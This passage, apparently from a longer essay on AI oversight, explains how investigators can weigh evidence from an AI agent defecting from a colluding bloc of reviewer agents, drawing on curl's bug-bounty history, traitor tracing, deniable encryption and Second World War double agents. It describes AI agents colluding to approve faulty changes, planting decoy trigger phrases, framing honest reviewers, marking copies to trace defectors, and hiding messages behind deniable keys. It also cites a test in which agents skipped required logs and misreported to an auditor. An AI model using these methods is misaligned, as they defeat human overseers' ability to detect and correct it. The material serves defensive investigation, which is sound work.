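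False reports are less dangerous but can take a lot of time. curl began paying for vulnerability reports in 2019, and the program went well for years, with 87 confirmed vulnerabilities for a little over $100,000. Then people began sending reports that they had generated with AI and apparently not checked. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) examines one in which the supposedly faulty function did not exist, the crash did not happen and the debugging session was made up. The share of reports that maintainers confirmed fell from over 15 percent to under 5 percent in 2025, and curl stopped paying at the end of January 2026.

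The number of reports dropped substantially at first, but curl had also changed where people should send them, so ending the reward may not explain the whole drop. Within months the reports were back, even without a reward. They were now mostly accurate, and they put more strain on the maintainers. In *The pressure*, Stenberg describes more than one detailed report a day, twice the 2025 rate, and working days spent almost entirely on checking them. Each report takes hours to days to check, and the better ones take longer. A company that offers immunity for exploits should expect something similar, since a well-written report of a real but trivial bug can't be dismissed quickly.

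The worst risk is that the offer may produce new exploits. An agent that has none, whether it is innocent or a defector that only ever approved changes, can earn the reward by writing one. A made-up message key wastes some of the company's time, but a working exploit written for the reward is a new way to break into the company's own server, with copies in the agent's memory, the logs and the testers' machines. CISA's guide warns that a secret shared among many participants is more likely to leak, even by accident. If the flaw is in someone else's software, it may also stay unfixed for a while. Two weeks after the scanning service's email, eleven of the bugs it had reported to curl were still waiting for a fix.

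### Asking where the flaw is

Investigators can avoid much of this by asking which program and version has the flaw, which part of the code it is in, what conditions trigger it, and what it would let an attacker do that the rules forbid. Ordinary disclosure programs already work this way. In CISA's guide, a summary of the vulnerability is an acceptable minimum for a report, as is a proof of concept.

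With a location, investigators can write their own harmless test that only reads the random string. They then don't have to run the defector's code, which could contain a trap. The first check is also quick, because a search for a made-up function name will find nothing. A capable model can now do most of the work of writing the test, so avoiding that work is no longer a good reason to demand finished code. The location is still sensitive because the same model could turn it into an attack, so investigators should keep it out of any system that other agents can read.

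The location of a vulnerability and a working exploit for it are about equally weak evidence of a plot. The finished script can contain more evidence, such as the accounts it would use, the files it would copy, or a passage that also appears in another agent's notes. If the defector says the script already exists, investigators should ask where it is stored and collect it themselves. This gives them the file's creation date and a record of who opened it, which a copy from the defector would lack, and they can read the script without running it. They should not pay extra for code the defector writes after the conversation begins.

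## Decoy artifacts supplied by the bloc

A decoy artifact is one that a bloc lets a defector pass on, either to mislead investigators or to identify the defector. Suppose investigators find the break-in script where the defector said it was, with a creation date in March and a record of four agents opening it. Nobody wrote the file last week to satisfy the investigators, but the bloc may have planted it earlier in case one of its members talked.

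The defector may be lying or honest. A planted defector still works for the bloc and knows what the artifact is for. An honest defector may have received a false phrase because the other members did not trust it. Even a perfect lie detector would not catch this, because the honest defector believes the phrase is real when handing it over.

Investigators can learn more by tracing how the artifact reached the defector. If the logs show that another agent sent it the phrase, and the defector repeated the phrase correctly, investigators should look at the sender next. If the logs show that the defector wrote the file itself, it may be lying, or it may have made something up under pressure without any bloc's help. A message in the logs does not fully clear the defector, though, because its partners could have staged the message.

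A lying defector can also give the same excuse as an honest one, that someone must have supplied a false key. During the Second World War the British security service, MI5, caught German spies in Britain and ran many of them as double agents in the Double-Cross System. Several times these agents reported preparations for an invasion of Norway that never came. Their controllers expected each false report to discredit the agent who sent it, but German intelligence officers usually explained the error without blaming the agent. They assumed, for example, that the plan had changed or that dummy landing craft had fooled an honest observer. Investigators who hear the false-key excuse should therefore trust the next key from that defector less, whether or not they believe the excuse.

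No published experiment has tested whether AI agents prepare decoys for a possible defector, or how often investigators would fall for them. The closest is Cahyono's exploratory test of whether colluding GPT-6-Luna agents would cover for a partner in front of an auditor, and none did. In 50 of 60 decisions they accepted work without the log that the rules required, and then told the auditor that the log had not arrived. Agents that won't tell a simple lie for a partner seem unlikely to prepare an elaborate one, but the test covered only one model that had learned to break one rule. Most of this section therefore draws on human espionage and cryptography.

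### What a bloc could use decoys for

The easiest decoy for the bloc to make is a trigger phrase that does nothing, which it gives to a member whose loyalty it doubts. If that member defects, its best evidence fails when investigators test it, and they may then dismiss the true parts of its account as well.

In the earlier example, a missing artifact lowered confidence from 20 percent to just under 10. If the bloc has given decoys to half of the members who would otherwise have had real ones, only 30 percent of true reports come with a working artifact instead of 60 percent, and a failure lowers confidence only to about 16 percent. Investigators should count the failure against that phrase and ask who supplied it.

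A bloc can also give away something real but minor to gain trust. MI5's *Agent GARBO* describes a letter that Juan Pujol (GARBO), a double agent in the Double-Cross System, sent the Germans before the Allied landings in North Africa in November 1942. It accurately reported that a convoy painted in Mediterranean camouflage had left the Clyde, and it was postmarked well before the landings, but MI5 had timed it to arrive too late to be of use. The Germans replied, "we are sorry they arrived too late but your last reports were magnificent."

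MI5 used that trust in 1944, when GARBO reported three days after the Normandy landings that they were a diversion and that the main attack would come in the Pas de Calais. Germany kept two armored and 19 infantry divisions there through July and August. A bloc could do something similar by revealing the phrase "as per the Tuesday note" in the week it already planned to stop using it. The phrase would pass every test, and investigators would be more inclined to believe the defector when it told them that the other reviewers were not colluding.

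The bloc can also use correct predictions as decoys. GARBO arranged for his German contacts to listen at three o'clock on the morning of D-Day, when he would tell them that the invasion force was about to leave for France. The German radio operator wasn't listening, but GARBO's reputation still improved once the Germans saw what they had missed. If a defector predicts that the bloc will move its messages to a new folder on Friday, the bloc can make that come true with almost no effort. A prediction deserves credit in proportion to how much the bloc must sacrifice to fulfill it and how much time it gives investigators to act.

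Other decoys frame an innocent agent. A reviewer that keeps rejecting faulty changes is an obvious target, because investigators who shut it down remove an obstacle for the bloc while believing they have made progress. The decoy might be a message posted under the honest reviewer's name, which is why records with issued identities are useful. It might also be a real exchange in which the reviewer answered "fine, thanks" to a message it did not understand. A membership list with 39 guilty names and one innocent one is particularly dangerous, because investigators who check ten names at random will miss the innocent one three times out of four.

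The last use of a decoy is to find out who talked.

### Marked copies

To identify a defector, the bloc gives each member a slightly different version of the same secret and watches which version investigators act on. Half of the members might hear that the script will run at 2:00 and half that it will run at 2:10. A small difference in a folder name splits each half again. Every two-way difference doubles the number of versions, so six differences give 64 versions, enough for a bloc of 41, and 11 differences give 2,048.

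The bloc learns only from the details it can see investigators use. If they visibly act on three of the 11, the list of suspects shrinks from 2,048 to 256, and if they visibly act on all 11, it shrinks to one.

Marked copies can defeat an otherwise careful reporting system. In the scheme from Liu and colleagues, the whistleblower's first message contains only an anonymous address and the number of colluding agents. Later evidence may still carry a mark. Even the number could serve as a mark if the bloc had told its members different totals and then learned what the report said.

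Cryptographers have studied how companies can use the same technique to protect secrets. *Tracing Traitors* (Chor, Fiat and Naor, 1994) presents schemes for finding the source of a leak when many people have legitimate access to the same data. For example, a pay-television company wants to know which subscriber gave a pirate the keys to its broadcasts, so it gives each subscriber a different set of keys that unlocks the same broadcasts.

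One of their schemes arranges the keys in rows. Each subscriber gets one key from every row, and a decoder needs a key from every row to work. To handle two traitors, the company puts eight keys in each row. If two traitors mix their keys to build a pirate decoder, at least half of its keys must come from one of them. An innocent subscriber would match only about one key in eight. With enough rows, the company can reliably tell that traitor from an innocent subscriber.

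A bloc could issue personal keys in this way. The television company can buy a pirate decoder and examine it, but the bloc would have to get hold of the key that the defector handed over. Investigators can prevent that by using the key only on an isolated system and keeping it out of any log that other agents can read.

Simple marks also fail when two members compare their copies. Suppose two defectors' copies differ in five of the 11 places. The defectors can see those five differences and choose either version at each one, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations, 30 of which match neither of their own copies. In a bloc with 2,048 members, each of those 30 belongs to another member, whom the bloc would wrongly blame. But the defectors cannot see the six marks on which they agree, so if investigators visibly acted on all six, the bloc could still narrow its list to 32 members.

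In *Collusion secure fingerprinting for digital data* (1998), Boneh and Shaw used those invisible marks to trace users who compare their copies to find the marks and alter them to mask their identities. Their basic solution puts the marks into numbered blocks and shuffles the positions, so that users cannot tell which block a mark belongs to. In block 7, the marks are 1 for users 1 to 7 and 0 for everyone else, and in block 8, they are 1 for users 1 to 8 and 0 for everyone else. Only user 8 has different marks in the two blocks. A group without user 8 cannot tell the blocks apart, so whatever it does to the marks, both blocks should end up with about the same share of 1s. If the shares differ sharply, user 8 took part.

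A code that still works when members compare copies must be much longer. A well-known later code needs about 100*t*² ln(*N*/ε) marks to trace a group of *t* members out of *N* with error probability ε. For two defectors among 2,048 members and an error probability of 1 percent, that is about 4,900 marks, whereas 11 are enough if nobody compares copies. A trigger phrase or a folder name is too short to hold thousands of marks, though a long message archive might.

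Investigators who have two defectors can compare the defectors' copies. They should avoid acting on any detail that differs between the copies, and use as few of the other details as they can. Two accounts that agree on everything important but differ in trivial details suggest that somebody expected a leak. Faulty memory could produce the same differences, so it is worth checking whether the logs show each defector receiving its own version.

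### Keys that open a harmless message

A key can be a decoy even when it decrypts a genuine message into sensible text. Usually an encrypted text can be decrypted to only one message, which commits the sender to that message. Canetti, Dwork and colleagues (1997) asked in *Deniable Encryption* whether encryption could avoid this commitment. In their scenario, someone records an encrypted message and later demands to see everything the sender used to make it. The sender hands over false random choices, or a false key if the two parties shared one, which make the recorded text look like the encryption of a different message.

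The simplest example is a cipher in which each letter of a random key shifts one letter of the message. Counting A as 0, the key MXKQT turns ERASE into QOKIX, and the key FUXGQ turns LUNCH into the same text. Anyone who has the encrypted text can find a key for any five-letter word by subtracting the word from the text, letter by letter. If the bloc gave a doubtful member FUXGQ, that member would honestly report that the others were talking about lunch.

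A key as long as its message is already suspect under Shannon's measure. A bloc could avoid that suspicion by packing two long messages into one file, each with its own short key, and giving some members only the key to the harmless message. The file would be longer than that message requires, so investigators should ask what the rest is for, although it may be innocent padding.

Canetti and colleagues also built a scheme for parties who have never shared a key. It uses special numbers that only the recipient can tell apart from random ones. The sender transmits a list of numbers, with an odd count of special ones to send a 1 and an even count to send a 0. If someone later demands an explanation, the sender claims that one of the special numbers was random. This lowers the apparent count by one and changes the 1 to a 0, and nobody without the recipient's secret can prove the claim false.

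An outsider can still detect the lie statistically, and making this less likely requires longer encrypted text. The length grows in proportion to 1/δ, where δ limits how well an outsider can tell a false explanation from a true one. Reducing δ a thousandfold makes every message about a thousand times as long. The researchers found an efficient alternative with a weaker guarantee, in which the sender decides when encrypting whether to keep the option of lying later.

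This kind of encryption, like the off-the-record chat protocol, leaves truthful defectors without proof. Canetti and colleagues point out that a sender who can open any message in several ways cannot convince anyone that a particular opening is authentic.

The company's own records can help here too. If they include the random choices the sender really made, the false ones will not match them. Deniability also does not protect messages that investigators dictate before the sender encrypts them. If the defector agrees to stay in the bloc for another day, investigators can choose what it sends and watch how the others respond.

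Otherwise, the best check is to look for what is missing from the decoded messages. Messages in a harmless layer may be usable to correctly predict harmless things, such as which reviewer is on duty. If the five reviewers keep approving faulty changes in a coordinated way, and that coordination never appears in the decoded messages, the agents have another channel or another key.

### How decoys change the odds

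In the earlier example, 60 percent of true reports and only 5 percent of false reports produced a working artifact, so seeing one raised confidence from 20 percent to 75 percent. If a bloc gives up enough real secrets that 40 percent of false reports produce one, the likelihood ratio falls from 12 to 1.5. A working artifact then moves the odds from 1:4 to 1.5:4, which raises confidence to only 27 percent.

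That looks like a disaster for artifacts, but "false" covers two very different situations. There may be no bloc at all, or there may be a bloc that the defector describes wrongly. Only an existing bloc can sacrifice a secret. The invented figures in this table produce the same 40 percent for false reports as a whole:

| Situation | Confidence before | Chance of a working artifact | Confidence after |
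|---|---|---|---|
| A bloc exists and the report is true | 20% | 60% | 27% |
| A bloc exists and the report is misleading | 33% | 90% | 67% |
| No bloc exists | 47% | 5% | 5% |

Confidence that the report is true barely moves, while confidence that some bloc exists rises from 53 percent to about 95 percent. Investigators would have good reason to keep looking, but they could put very little trust in the list of names. A spurious trigger or a freshly written exploit would raise confidence in a bloc's existence much less, because neither requires a bloc.

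An artifact that a bloc would be reluctant to give up is stronger evidence. Suppose that 30 percent of true reports include one and only 10 percent of false ones do. The likelihood ratio is then 3, so receiving such an artifact raises confidence in the report from 20 percent to 43 percent. Because most truthful defectors won't have one either, its absence lowers confidence only to about 16 percent.

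### What decoys cost the bloc

If a bloc sacrifices a working backdoor, the company will repair the reviewer, study how the backdoor got there and search for others like it. The bloc loses little if the backdoor was about to become useless, as GARBO's convoy report was, so investigators should ask when an artifact would have lost its value. A reward for defectors also reduces the bloc's net loss. For example, Germany spent about £85,000 on its agents in Britain between 1940 and 1945, nearly enough to fund the British operation that was deceiving it.

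A bigger obstacle is that the bloc has to start using its decoys long before it knows whether anyone will defect, because a trigger phrase that appears in the logs only during the week before the defector's report looks planted. The agents in the Hugging Face incident showed little sign of such foresight, since they made hardly any effort to hide from people.

The bloc must also keep its own members from relying on the fakes. If every member knows that a folder is a decoy, a real defector will point this out. If only the leaders know, ordinary members will leave messages there that nobody reads, or act on instructions that the leaders did not mean. These failures should appear in logs as unanswered questions and duplicated work. A folder that members have used successfully for months is therefore unlikely to be only a decoy, though the bloc may still have decided to surrender it.

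MI5 had to work hard to keep its double agents' reports consistent. Officials from several departments met every week from January 1941 to May 1945 to decide what the agents could tell the Germans. The reports could not contradict each other on easily checked facts or resemble each other too closely. GARBO's files alone filled more than fifty volumes. Language models can write that much in an afternoon, so the work would be much less of an obstacle for an AI bloc. But the bloc must still get the story to every agent that has to keep to it, and investigators might find the extra messages this requires.

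### When suspicion goes too far

Investigators who know all this may start to see decoys everywhere. Anthony Blunt, one of the Cambridge Five who spied on Britain for the Soviet Union, worked inside MI5 during the Second World War and sent Moscow so much intelligence that, according to MI5, it seemed too good to be true. In 1943 Soviet intelligence wrongly concluded that all five were part of a British deception, and it did not change its mind until a few months before D-Day. Britain did run such deceptions at the time, through its double-cross system, but against Germany.

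The CIA made a similar mistake with Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer who defected in early 1964. An earlier defector, Anatoliy Golitsyn, had warned that the KGB would send false defectors to discredit him, and James Angleton, the CIA's head of counterintelligence, believed him. Nosenko had also exaggerated his rank and, to get the Americans to take him at once, invented a telegram ordering him back to Moscow. The CIA held him in harsh confinement for more than three years before it accepted that he was genuine.

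Critics called the theory behind his treatment the "Monster Plot". The CIA's *James J. Angleton, Anatoliy Golitsyn, and the "Monster Plot"* (2011) describes it as a fixation on moles. Another CIA study calls this style of analysis "mirror reading" and finds that it impeded the development of new sources.

Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, reviewed the case in a 1987 article, *Nosenko: Five Paths to Judgment*, and concluded that Nosenko was a real defector. The five paths are different ways of deciding whether a source is genuine:

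- asking what motive the other side would have for sending him
- looking for anomalies and inconsistencies in his story
- comparing his information with that of a source already trusted
- adding up what his information cost the other side
- working out what each theory predicts and waiting for new evidence

The Nosenko case shows how some of these checks can go wrong. His story was full of anomalies, but frightened people who want asylum tell lies, and a real defector's account may contain as many anomalies as a false one's. Comparing a story with a trusted source's account depends on choosing the right source, and Angleton's staff had chosen Golitsyn. Counting what the KGB had lost should have helped Nosenko, whose leads pointed to hidden microphones in the American embassy in Moscow and to a spy in the British Admiralty. Believers in the plot replied that Golitsyn had already put both at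 risk, so the KGB had lost little.

That reply was reasonable for any single lead, but applied to every lead it makes a theory impossible to test. If investigators take worthless information to show that the defector is a plant, and valuable information to show that the KGB was willing to give up real secrets, the likelihood ratio is always 1 and no evidence can change anybody's mind. They can avoid this by writing down beforehand which result would count in the defector's favor.

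A company has better options than the CIA did. It can examine a defector's records, question a restored copy of the defector without harming the original investigation, and test many of the defector's claims on isolated systems. So it has less excuse for judging the defector by whether its story sounds right.

### Checks that still work

Agreement between two defectors proves little if they got their information from the same source. The double agent GARBO's reports seemed to come from a network of 27 sub-agents, whom he and his MI5 case officer had invented. Two honest defectors will also agree if they received the same false key. Investigators should start by questioning defectors separately, and should find out how each one got the information before treating their agreement as corroboration.

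Wartime interrogators tested travelers who claimed to have escaped through France and Spain by asking them to describe the ferry at a river that real travelers would have crossed by bridge. Investigators could likewise ask a defector about a subfolder that never existed. But language models often go along with a false premise even when they aren't hiding anything, so investigators should first try the same question on agents whose history they know.

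Investigators do better to check a report against facts they have established privately. Pujol began writing his reports in Lisbon, before he had visited Britain, and told the Germans that men in Glasgow "would do anything for a litre of wine." Anyone who knew Glasgow would have doubted him. The German officers apparently did not, and after the fall of France in 1940 they had few sources in Britain to compare him with. The test works only if the bloc does not know that investigators have these facts, because a bloc will readily confess to a channel it believes they have already found.

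Questions can give these facts away. MI5 learned a good deal about German plans from the questions the Germans asked its double agents. In 1940 the Germans wanted to know about coastal defenses, which suggested an invasion, and by the spring of 1941 they were asking about food rations, which suggested a long blockade. MI5 also had one of GARBO's invented agents offer to set up a submarine refueling base in Venezuela, to see whether Germany was refueling in the Caribbean. Investigators who ask a planted defector only about the login server will show the bloc where they are looking, so they should also ask questions whose answers they don't need.

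Asking for something whose loss would cripple the bloc makes deception damaging to the bloc, but investigators may misjudge what is crippling. They can test this afterwards. If they disable the trigger phrase and the five named reviewers go on approving faulty changes at the same rate, the phrase was not essential. Demanding such an item from every defector would also be a mistake, because a minor member of a bloc may know one thing exactly. MI5 found that a seaman with precise knowledge of one convoy could be a more useful source than someone who talked to ministers.

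The order in which defectors come forward is weak evidence of their honesty. Idowu and colleagues propose a race to confess, but this also favors a planted defector whose artifact has been ready for months. A developer could still reward speed but withhold most of the reward until investigators have checked whether the account left out anything important.

Delaying visible action protects an honest source and keeps the bloc from learning whether its decoy worked. MI5 was unusually lucky to learn from intercepted messages which reports German intelligence believed. Investigators can copy logs and test phrases in isolation without changing anything that members can see. When they have to act, they can hide the reason, for instance by saving each reviewer's memory and then restarting all the reviewers during routine maintenance. Faulty changes may keep going through while investigators wait,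 and an imminent attack would rule out waiting.

Someone other than the person who brought in the defector should judge its evidence. German spy-masters owed much of their standing to their agents, so they defended those agents against doubts from Berlin long after the doubts were justified. An employee or AI investigator that gets credit for a successful defector has the same incentive to defend it.

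Finding a real member or a working backdoor is also a poor reason to stop searching. MI5 reports that German intelligence in Spain received so much material from GARBO that it made no further attempt to infiltrate Britain. A method biologists use to count animals can give a rough estimate of how many members remain unfound. Suppose investigators find six members on their own, the defector names ten, and three are on both lists. The defector named half of the members that investigators found, so it probably named about half of the bloc, which would then have about 20 members. The two lists together contain 13, so about seven would remain unfound.

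A planted defector can exploit the estimate's assumption that the two lists are independent. If the bloc knows which six members investigators have found, the defector can name all six along with four that the bloc is willing to lose. The estimate then comes out at ten, and the ten named members appear to be the whole bloc.
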